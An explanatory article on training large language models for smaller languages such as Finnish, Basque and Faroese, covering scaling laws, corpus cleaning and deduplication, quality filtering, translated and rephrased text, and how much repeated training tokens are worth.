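# Training a large language model for a smaller language when the text must be repeated

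## Why a smaller language runs out of training text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this in pretraining, when it reads a very large body of ordinary text (web pages, books, news, forum posts) and predicts each next piece from what came before. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Pretraining gives the model its command of a language and most of its factual knowledge, and it is the stage that needs enormous amounts of text. English has enough, but most other languages do not, so a developer who wants a model for Finnish, Basque or Faroese usually trains on the same text several times.

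### Tokens, loss and passes

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, and the model's loss is the average over many positions. An average loss of 2.1 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 12%. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, a little after each batch of text to reduce the loss. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size.

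A pass, or epoch, is one complete reading of the training text. A model that makes R passes over a corpus of U unique tokens processes D = R × U training tokens. The largest Finnish model trained from scratch in *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) processed 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 38 billion, so R was a little under 8.

During the first pass through the training text, every sentence is new, so the loss can fall only if the model gets better at predicting text in general. From the second pass on, it can also fall because the model has memorised particular sentences. To distinguish the two, developers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on it, called the validation loss. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is overfitting, which means it is fitting its training text more closely at the expense of text it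 has never seen. *Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated training text as the normal condition for most of the world's languages, and cites earlier work in which larger models began to overfit after fewer passes.

### The Chinchilla law and the 20-token rule

The standard estimate of how much text a model needs comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula, a scaling law, to the final losses:

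L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The researchers estimated A, B, a and b from their runs. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of A/N^a.

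More parameters and more tokens both lower the loss, so the law yields a best model size only once there is a budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, then, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by a × 1% of its value and the text term rises by b × 1% of its value. The best split is the one at which these two changes cancel:

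a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/a), so the number of tokens per parameter is the same for any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example with an exponent of 0.35, where the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter if B is about 2.85 times A.

The real exponents differ slightly, and the constants have a history. Those that DeepMind published imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's own more direct estimates of 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205.1 billion for a 10-billion one. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research group Epoch AI, traced the discrepancy to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the law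 again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the balance condition gives about 266 billion tokens for a model of 13.3 billion parameters, or 20 per parameter. The ratio falls from about 23 at 1 billion parameters to about 18 at 70 billion. It is also approximate because the standard error on B is more than half of B. Text quality may matter too, since Besiroglu and colleagues mention work in which better text lowered the best ratio. DeepMind got similar results when it repeated one of its analyses on a second web corpus and on computer code, but it did not repeat the analysis on a smaller language.

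DeepMind also tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training the older Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but many developers now go far beyond that. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they do so on purpose, because a small model with a great deal of training takes little compute to run afterwards. Developers therefore often need more text than the rule suggests. The law was also fitted only to runs that covered less than one full pass of their corpus, so the D in the formula counts fresh tokens. A small corpus may have to be repeated, and a repeated token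 is worth less than a fresh one.

### The Finnish shortfall in numbers

The largest model that Luukkonen and colleagues trained from scratch has 13.3 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size needs 266 billion tokens. Their Finnish corpus held 38 billion, one seventh of that, which is enough for a model of 1.9 billion parameters. The 38 billion includes oversampling, because the developers showed some sources, such as Wikipedia, more than once within each pass. With every source counted once, the sampling weights they report imply about 34 billion unique tokens.

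The refitted law shows where a lack of text raises the loss. Its constants come from DeepMind's corpus, so the absolute losses would differ for Finnish, but the proportions are still useful.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion | 38 billion | 0.286 | 0.281 | 2.384 |
| 13.3 billion | 38 billion | 0.145 | 0.281 | 2.244 |
| 13.3 billion | 266 billion | 0.145 | 0.138 | 2.100 |

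The larger model still performs better than the smaller one after a single pass over the same 38 billion tokens. The 20-token rule is about using computation efficiently and doesn't limit model size. But the larger model takes seven times the computation, and about two thirds of its avoidable loss now comes from the shortage of text. A developer with that much computation could also use it to process more tokens. In Finnish, in 2023, the additional tokens had to be repeats.

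### How much text different languages have

The collections have grown since then. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of web text from a European academic consortium, with about 30 trillion tokens in close to 200 languages. English accounts for 16 trillion of them, Finnish for 73 billion, Norwegian for 52 billion and Basque for 3.2 billion. The other large open collection is FineWeb2, from the AI company Hugging Face. Version 2.1.0 has about as much Norwegian (53 billion tokens) but only 48 billion tokens of Finnish and 1.5 billion of Basque. Oepen and colleagues counted both collections with the same tokenizer, so the differences come from which web archives each project used and how it filtered them.

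The figures are patchier for languages with less than a billion tokens. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) puts the Somali part of the previous HPLT release at about 505 million tokens and reports that 17.3% of it was exact duplicates. *FineWeb-2-fao* (2025) gives roughly 95 million words of Faroese in 261,937 documents. For *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues gathered about 24 billion words of Norwegian but only 40 million of Northern Sámi, which has 15,000 to 25,000 speakers.

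| Language | Text | Source | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion tokens | Oepen and colleagues | 800 billion |
| Finnish | 73 billion tokens | Oepen and colleagues | 3.7 billion |
| Norwegian | 52 billion tokens | Oepen and colleagues | 2.6 billion |
| Basque | 3.2 billion tokens | Oepen and colleagues | 160 million |
| Somali | 505 million tokens | *SomaliWeb v1* | 25 million |
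| Faroese | 95 million words | *FineWeb-2-fao* | about 10 million |
| Northern Sámi | 40 million words | Samuel and colleagues | about 4 million |

The last column assumes two tokens per word for Faroese and Northern Sámi. A model of 10 million parameters is far too small for the general uses people now expect of a language model.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Fewer than 6 million people speak Finnish as a native language, yet FineWeb2 has nearly as much Finnish as Arabic, for which Jeha and colleagues give about 55 billion tokens. Many languages are not in the collection at all. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* repository lists more than 1,800 languages, while *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the collection, puts the number of languages in the world at over 7,000. The paper also puts the needs of recent training runs at trillions of tokens.

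Even modest models can quickly run out of new text in a smaller language. To compare text collections, Oepen and colleagues trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the text wherever a language had less than that. This meant 31 passes through their Basque text and about 1.4 through their Finnish text.

### Why tokenizers change the count

Token counts depend on the tokenizer as well as the text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common sequences in the sample become single tokens, so a tokenizer whose sample was mostly English has whole English words in its vocabulary and splits words in other languages into several tokens. Finnish words are split more than most, because Finnish builds long words out of many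 endings and so has very many word forms. Luukkonen and colleagues made their own Finnish tokenizer for this reason, with an unusually large vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

Samuel and colleagues measured the effect on the languages of Norway by comparing the tokenizer of Mistral-Nemo-12B, an English-centred model, with one they built on their own mixture of mostly Nordic text.

| Tokens per word | Mistral-Nemo tokenizer | New tokenizer |
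|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Bokmål | 1.79 | 1.22 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.87 | 1.28 |
| Northern Sámi | 2.63 | 1.82 |

The new tokenizer used fewer tokens per word despite its much smaller vocabulary, 51,200 tokens against 131,072, so the text used to build the vocabulary matters most here. At the Bokmål rates, 24 billion words come to about 43 billion tokens with the old tokenizer and 29 billion with the new one. For the same corpus, the 20-token rule therefore gives a model of 2.1 billion parameters with the old tokenizer and 1.5 billion with the new one. Samuel and colleagues put the figure at 1 billion. The rule can give an order of magnitude, but it is too imprecise for choosing between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters.

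For the same reason, token counts from different projects cannot be compared directly. The 73 billion Finnish tokens in HPLT 3.0 were counted with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, and the 38 billion of 2023 with one built for Finnish, so the Finnish corpus has not necessarily doubled. Oepen and colleagues used the Gemma tokenizer for every language and collection in their comparison to avoid this problem. Counting words or characters also avoids it, though a word count doesn't reflect that Finnish words are longer than English ones.

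### The choices open to a developer

A developer who has collected all the available text in the target language, the smaller language the model is meant to serve, can train a smaller model, which suits the corpus but predicts less well than a larger one with enough text would. The developer can instead keep the larger model and make more passes over the corpus, at the risk of overfitting. A third option is to add text in other languages, either close relatives or English, so that the model continues to train on new tokens. The developer can also take a model that someone else has trained, usually on far more text and mostly in English, and continue its pretraining in the target language. Samuel and colleagues combined the last three options to train a model of 11.4 billion parameters, roughly ten times the size that their Norwegian text alone would have justified.

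## Enlarging and cleaning the corpus before repeating it

The choice between a smaller model, more passes over the text, and adding text in other languages depends on U, the number of unique tokens in the target language. The raw size of a download overstates U, sometimes by several times. The work before training is therefore to collect as much text as possible, then remove duplicates, filter out poor pages, and count what remains with the tokenizer the model will use.

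### From raw web pages to unique tokens

Most text for a smaller language comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe in full in *From Data to Device* how they turned these snapshots into a German corpus to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model for phones. They started with 4.83 trillion words from 107 snapshots and finished with 0.94 trillion.

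Gold and colleagues kept only pages labelled as German, then deleted lines made up mostly of digits, capitals or repeated phrases. They dropped documents that were too short or had too few common function words, as well as pages from blocklisted addresses and pages full of profanity. They removed duplicates after applying these simple rules, because duplicate removal takes more computation and there was then less text to process. They adapted the rules from English projects to suit German words. The rules would need similar adjustment for Finnish, because a limit on average word length that suits English could throw out ordinary Finnish pages.

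Exact copies are easy to find, since identical texts give identical fingerprints. Near-copies, such as a news agency story with a new first paragraph, need a method like MinHash. It cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into an arbitrary number with a hash function, and keeps only the smallest number. If two documents share a fraction s of all the runs found in either, the chance that their smallest numbers agree is s. Doing this with more than a hundred different hash functions gives each document a row of numbers. Gold and colleagues used 9 groups of 13 numbers, and a pair became a suspected duplicate if all 13 numbers agreed in any group. The probability of that is:

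1 − (1 − s^13)^9

This gives a 93% chance of detecting two documents that share 90% of their runs as duplicates, 40% for two that share 80%, and 8% for two that share 70%, so many edited copies survive. Gold and colleagues also searched each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years can survive once per snapshot.

The share of near-duplicates left behind grows with the corpus. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) examined DCLM-baseline, an English web corpus whose makers had also removed duplicates piece by piece. Near-duplicates made up 33% of a version built from a small part of the crawl and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much.

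Duplicates raise the true number of passes above the number the developer planned. If a fraction d of the corpus consists of surplus copies, R planned passes are really R/(1 − d) passes on average. In the Somali collection, where 17.3% of the text was exact duplicates, 8 planned passes become nearly 10. Oversampling, as in the Finnish corpus of 2023, also increases the number of passes over the favoured sources. If a passage has 5 copies in a source that is shown 3 times per pass, the model sees it 120 times in 8 passes.

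### What a small repeated part does to a model

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the effect of repeating a small part of the training data. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 90% were fresh text and 10% came from a small pool that was repeated many times. A pool of 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, raised the loss of an 800-million-parameter model to that of a model with 340 to 400 million parameters.

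The damage was greatest at a middling number of repeats. A large pool read a few times did little harm, and so did a tiny pool read many thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that in between, the model can just about memorise the pool and uses much of its capacity to do so. In their runs the worst damage came when the training loss on the repeated pool approached zero, which developers can use as a warning sign. The models also got much worse at copying a passage from earlier in the same text. With 3% repeated tokens, some copied only as well as a model with a third of the parameters, though their overall loss was no worse than that of a model 15% smaller.

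The experiment trained every model on 100 billion tokens, whatever its size. That is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model and far more for the smaller ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, redid the experiment with budgets proportional to model size, from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on already deduplicated English web text. Again, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool.

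Here too, the loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, at between 1.0% and 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats. The 34-million-parameter model did worst when trained 1,400 times on a pool of about 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model did worst when trained 155 times on a pool of about 4.5 million tokens.

A rise of about 3% in loss is significant because training can't remove most of the loss. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to their runs without repeats and estimated that no amount of training could remove 2.365 of a total loss of about 3. As a share of the part that training can reduce, the rise is several times larger. The curve is also so flat that small gains take a lot of computation. At 20 tokens per parameter and the worst repeat count, the 344-million-parameter model only matched the loss of a run without repeats that used 67% as much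 computation. The smallest models wasted about 19% of their computation. These percentages are rough because the curve rests on only six runs, but the peak itself appeared at all the model sizes.

Larger models reach their worst point at fewer repeats. The fitted relation is:

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10^10 / N^0.96

For a model of 13.3 billion parameters this comes to about 4. That figure is extrapolated from models a fortieth of the size, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that the formula breaks down for very large models. Hernandez and colleagues had similarly extrapolated that only two repeats would harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they thought longer training would reduce the harm. Both studies also left 90% of the training text unrepeated. In a small language the rest of the corpus is repeated too, and neither study tested the two together.

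The loss can also rise and then fall when the whole corpus is repeated. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports this for models trained on 100 million tokens, whose loss rose at 200 passes and came down later.

Removing every duplicate also has a drawback, because people copy good pages more than bad ones. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens sampled from DCLM-baseline in different ways, and averaged their scores on 22 tasks. Sampling that kept whole groups of duplicates scored 34.1, and removing near-duplicates from the entire corpus before sampling scored 41.7. Plain random sampling scored 44.4. It favours pages that had many copies, but leaves few duplicates in so small a sample. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven copies scored highest of these, at 45.8, though it discarded over 96% of the documents.

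The developer of a model for a small language can record how many copies each page had, delete the extra ones, and use the count as one sign of quality. Deduplication also becomes more useful as the number of passes over the corpus grows. In one comparison by Fang and colleagues, the ordinary corpus scored higher than a fully deduplicated one after one pass (55.0 to 53.3) but slightly lower after ten (49.0 to 49.5).

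### Strict filtering with more passes, or loose filtering with fewer

After removing duplicates, the developer decides how much of the remaining text is good enough to keep. Each page the filter rejects lowers U, so the same budget requires more passes.

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested this trade-off on the German part of FineWeb2, which has 496 million documents. A large language model graded a sample of 500,000 documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. The researchers trained three small models to imitate the grades and used them to grade the whole collection. About 5% of the documents passed all three tests, forming a 28-billion-token set called Dense-Core. The researchers then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller sets as needed. Each model's score is its average over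 six German benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and text completion.

| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.35 |
| Coherence filter | 100 billion | 1.0 | 36.48 |
| Information value filter | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.04 |
| Educational quality filter | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.62 |
| Dense-Core | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| MKC | 35 billion | 2.9 | 37.28 |
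| AA High | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

MKC and AA High are subsets of the same German collection, selected by other groups. Repeating a selected subset does not always help, since 4.8 passes over AA High gave a worse model than one pass over random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that graded and selected AA High's text. Its documents are also shorter, averaging 296 tokens against 1,150 in Dense-Core, and the study did not separate the two explanations. The number of passes alone cannot be the cause, because the Dense-Core model's score rose to 40.16 when the researchers doubled the budget to 200 billion tokens, which took 7.2 passes. A model that read 200 billion tokens of random text once scored 34.75.

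The gap was slightly wider at 1 billion parameters, where Dense-Core scored 41.97 and random text 36.83 on 100 billion tokens. Starting with random text and switching to Dense-Core halfway did worse than using Dense-Core throughout.

There are reasons to read the margin cautiously. Most of the benchmarks are school-style questions translated from English, and a filter for educational text selects the pages most like them. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the models only moved from 27.1% to 29.0%. Each set also had its own tokenizer, and Dense-Core needed 1.32 tokens per word against 1.49 for random text, so 100 billion tokens of it held about 13% more words. But Dense-Core also did better after instruction tuning, when three other language models judged 14.4% of its answers correct, against 9.1% for random text.

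Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, got the opposite result on English. They ranked web documents by quality and made nested sets of the best 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, from 26 million to 982 million tokens. They mixed each set with ordinary web text, which never ran out, and measured the loss on high-quality text. Looser filters did better than repeating the top 1%. By 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The best threshold loosened as training went on, with the top 5% leading until the top 10% overtook it at about 5 billion tokens.

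The two studies differ most in how much text was left after filtering. Dense-Core is about a thousand times larger than the top 1% set. The German models made 3.6 to 7.2 passes over Dense-Core in training, whereas a model trained on 30 billion tokens, a tenth of them from the top 1% set, would make about 115 passes over that set. The German model with 350 million parameters had 80 unique filtered tokens per parameter. The top 1% set has only 26 million tokens, less than one for every three parameters of even the smallest model in the English study.

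Fang and colleagues found a similar limit. Ten passes over the best tenth of an English corpus worked better than one pass over the whole corpus, provided that the researchers raised weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training. But the filtered text did worse when it had too few unique tokens for the model's size and the training budget gave few tokens per parameter.

The studies also measured different things. Loss on unseen text rises as soon as a model overfits, but benchmark scores can keep improving. In Fang and colleagues' runs, repetition gave diminishing improvements in loss on general web text, but the average score on 22 tasks showed no equally clear limit. Loss matters more to a developer who wants fluent prose in the target language than to one who wants correct answers to exam questions.

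For languages smaller than German, the amount of text decides the matter. The German collection comes to roughly 390 billion tokens, judging by the average document length in the random sample. Dense-Core is then about 7% of it and the information value set about 17%. If the same shares of the HPLT 3.0 collections passed those filters, a budget of 100 billion tokens would need these numbers of passes:

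| Language | No further filter | Information value filter | Dense-Core filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 1.4 | 8 | 19 |
| Norwegian | 1.9 | 12 | 27 |
| Basque | 31 | 190 | 440 |

The Finnish and Norwegian figures under the information value filter are close to the range that Aynetdinov and colleagues and Fang and colleagues tested successfully. The Dense-Core figures for both languages are well outside that range, and neither study supports hundreds of passes over a Basque core. A Basque developer should remove only the pages that are plainly junk.

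Gold and colleagues used little compute to choose a quality threshold for German pages. They scored the pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality and trained a test model on 20 billion tokens above each threshold. A threshold of 1 gave no gain over the basic rules, 2 gave a clear gain, and 3 added nothing more. They used 2 because it kept the most text of the thresholds that helped.

### Machine-translated text

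If the filtered corpus is still too small, a developer can make new text by translating good English pages. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) did this for 36 languages in *MultiSynt/MT*, starting with 155 million English documents, about 100 billion tokens, from the top quality grade of a filtered web corpus. They translated these with Tower+, a large language model specialised in translation, and with a family of small translation models with 75 to 230 million parameters. The small models work sentence by sentence, so the researchers split each document and put it back together afterwards. The result is about 4.8 trillion tokens, with 182 times as much Maltese text as HPLT 3.0 and 153 times as much Irish.

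One experiment compared models of 2.15 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native web text. On benchmark scores averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the final score of the native-text models, and finished about 15% higher.

Idahl and colleagues warn that this result may have nothing to do with translation. Only the English source text had passed a strict quality filter, so the translated pages may have been better than the native ones to begin with. Many of the benchmarks are translated from English, which also favours a model trained on translations.

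The order reversed on tests that Norwegians had written. Models trained on native text did better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they kept their lead throughout training. In blind comparisons of the models' writing, people preferred the native-text model in five of six languages, though some comparisons rested on as few as 20 judgments. The five languages in the main test are all fairly well supplied with text, so we can conclude little from the results about Maltese or Irish, where the new text would matter most.

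*Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) tested the small-corpus case more closely, with Indonesian and Tamil models of 124 to 774 million parameters. Some models were trained only on native text, some only on translations from English, and some on translations followed by a smaller amount of native text. The table gives accuracy for the largest Indonesian models.

| Training text | Sentiment | Inference | Toxic language | Grammar |
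|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 billion native tokens | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| 2.9 billion translated tokens | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| 2.9 billion translated, then 1 billion native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 54.5 |

In the grammar test, a model picks the correct sentence from two, so guessing scores 50. The model that read only translations did no better than guessing. A billion native tokens closed about 60% of the gap to the model trained on native text. Toxic language stayed difficult, which Velasco and Roque attribute to its dependence on local culture. They also tuned the models on translated examples for the first three tasks, which may have helped the models trained on translations.

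The gains in loss were clearer. Models trained on translations before native text predicted unseen native text better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. In Tamil, training on translations and then 2.5 billion native tokens gave a lower loss than training on 5 billion native tokens alone, even though the Tamil translator was poor. It scored 4.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian translator. Simplifying the English before translation raised the loss, probably because it removed variety in words and sentence structure.

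Neither study was designed to compare adding translated text with making more passes over the native text, which is the choice a developer with a small corpus faces. The evidence supports using translations to supplement native text, either mixing the two or training on the native text last.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, made by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat. For the twelve best-resourced languages, one model translated each English document, judged the result and rewrote the translations it had rejected. Adding this text to native text improved models' knowledge and reasoning compared with a baseline of public corpora. The paper lists changed meaning, broken document structure, and repetitive or unnatural wording as possible problems. Because fluent output can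 hide these problems, the project kept a link from every translation to its English source.

### Rephrased text

In rephrasing, a language model rewrites each page of text already in the target language, and the new version counts as new tokens. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common styles for English, clear encyclopedia-like prose and a series of questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) covers more styles, including rewriting a page as a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. That study varied the instructions, the rewriting model and the source text separately, and its best combination produced 486 billion tokens.

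Rephrasing can recover pages that fall just short of a strict quality filter. Gold and colleagues took 83.93 billion German tokens that scored between 1.5 and 2, just below their threshold. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, rewrote each page in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, which reduced the total to 73.33 billion tokens. A test model trained on 20 billion rephrased tokens did as well as one trained on the same number of original tokens from above the threshold. The test did not compare rephrased text with a second or fifth pass over the better originals.

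Rephrasing supplies new wording but few new facts, and the rewriting model has to write the target language well. German is an easy case. According to *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), the quality of generated text tends to fall as a language's resources shrink, and models may switch to a larger language partway through. A Faroese or Northern Sámi developer would therefore need native speakers to check samples before adding any generated text. Native, translated and rephrased tokens are also worth counting separately, because a page and its rephrased version share most of their content, so a corpus with both contains less new information than its token count suggests.

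## How much a repeated token is worth

Once the corpus is cleaned, its number of unique tokens, U, is fixed, so the developer can train longer on the target language alone only by making more passes. Researchers measure the benefit as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss as the repeated text. If four passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3.7 billion fresh tokens, the effective data is 3.7 billion.

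### Why a second pass still helps

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. The changes have to be small because a single batch is a poor sample of the language, so in one pass the model learns only part of what it could from each sentence. It learns more in a second pass, but that pass adds no new words or facts. The corpus's accidents, such as misspellings and odd turns of phrase, also push the parameters the same way on every pass, whereas in fresh text they would tend to cancel out.

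Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, is simple enough to make this exact. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analysed R passes over U noisy examples. The avoidable error that remains after many passes has three sources:

- The weights have not yet reached their best values. This error shrinks with the total number of steps, R × U, whether or not the examples are new.
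- Each noisy example knocks the weights about. This error is proportional to the step size, and a longer run can use smaller steps.
- The sample has only U examples. This error is σ²d/(2U), where σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of weights, and extra passes do not reduce it.

A repeated example is worth as much as a fresh one while the sampling error is small compared with the rest of the error, but once the sampling error dominates, another pass adds nothing. In the proof, this change happens when R is of the order of log U, so a larger corpus can be repeated more times before repetition stops helping. The proof assumes that each run uses the best constant step size, in which case the extra passes do no harm.

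In older theory, standard bounds on the error of stochastic gradient descent implied that one pass over the data was enough, although several passes often did better in practice. Xu, Qian and colleagues proved in *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (2021) that, for one class of problems, several passes reduce the error faster than one. According to *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025), reused examples are as useful as new ones for up to U^(a/b − 1) passes, where U is the number of distinct examples and a and b are exponents that describe the problem. With a = 3 and b = 2, this allows 1,000 passes over a million examples. Language models tolerate far fewer passes, so the useful numbers have to come from experiments.

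### The effective-data formula

The standard formula comes from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the effective data D' after R passes is:

D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)U

This is a geometric series, and its sum is:

D' = U + U × (1 − δ)/δ × [1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

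Writing k for (1 − δ)/δ makes the formula easier to read. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^(R−1) is close to e^(−(R−1)/k), which gives:

D' = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))]

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted k to their training runs and got 15.4, so δ is about 0.06 and each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Their paper uses R_D for the number of passes after the first, which is R − 1 here.

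For a few passes, (R − 1)/k is small and e^(−(R−1)/k) is close to 1 − (R − 1)/k. D' is then about R × U, so repeated text is worth nearly as much as fresh text. As the number of passes grows, the exponential approaches zero and D' approaches U × (1 + k), or about 16U. Under this formula, a corpus of 1 billion tokens is never worth more than about 16 billion fresh tokens.

The table applies the formula to 1 billion unique tokens, with k rounded to 15.

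| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 40 billion | 14.9 billion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Repetition raises the loss by a smaller percentage than it reduces the effective number of tokens, D'. In the scaling law that the researchers fitted for their English corpus, the text term is 1488/D'^0.353. Eight passes give 18% less effective data than the same number of fresh tokens, but this raises the text term by only 7%, and that term is just part of the loss. The same exponent limits the gain from long training. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes 2.5 times the computation and lowers the text term by 12%, compared with 28% for fresh text.

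*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) describes a more extreme run, with 256 passes over a corpus of 134 million tokens. The model processed 34 billion tokens, but by the formula they were worth at most about 2.1 billion fresh ones. It performed well below a model trained only on fresh text, even with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

### The experiments behind the formula

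Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes. Most of the text came from C4, a filtered English web corpus. They always repeated the whole corpus, shuffled it after every pass, and measured validation loss.

One set of runs measured the effect of repetition. The researchers trained models of three sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter: 55 billion tokens for 2.8 billion parameters, 84 billion for 4.2 billion, and 178 billion for 8.7 billion. For each model size, they used eight corpora of different lengths, so the models made between 1 and 44 passes over their data. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation, so the differences between them came from repetition. The 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the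 one that read 178 billion fresh tokens.

Scores on 19 language tasks followed a similar pattern. The researchers rescaled the scores on each task so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100, then averaged them across tasks.

| Passes over C4 | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
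| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

The drop at 44 passes is clear at every size. The largest model's drop between 4 and 7 passes is less certain. Its scores come from single runs, while the smaller models' scores are averages of five, and about 2 of the 3.3 points it lost come from one task with only 56 questions. On OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, the 8.7-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 after one pass, 23.8 after seven and 15.9 after 44.

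The estimate of 15.4 for k is uncertain because it depends on how the law is fitted. It comes from a law that also discounts parameters beyond what the unique text calls for. When the researchers removed that discount and refitted the law, k fell to 2.9. They also fitted the geometric series directly, without the exponential approximation, and got a δ of about 0.01, which corresponds to a k of about 95.

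| Version of the law | k | Ceiling | Value of 8 passes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts repeated text and surplus parameters | 15.4 | 16.4U | 6.6U | 0.78 |
| Discounts repeated text only | 2.9 | 3.9U | 3.7U | 0.74 |
| Discounts both, as an exact geometric series | about 95 | about 96U | 7.7U | 0.81 |

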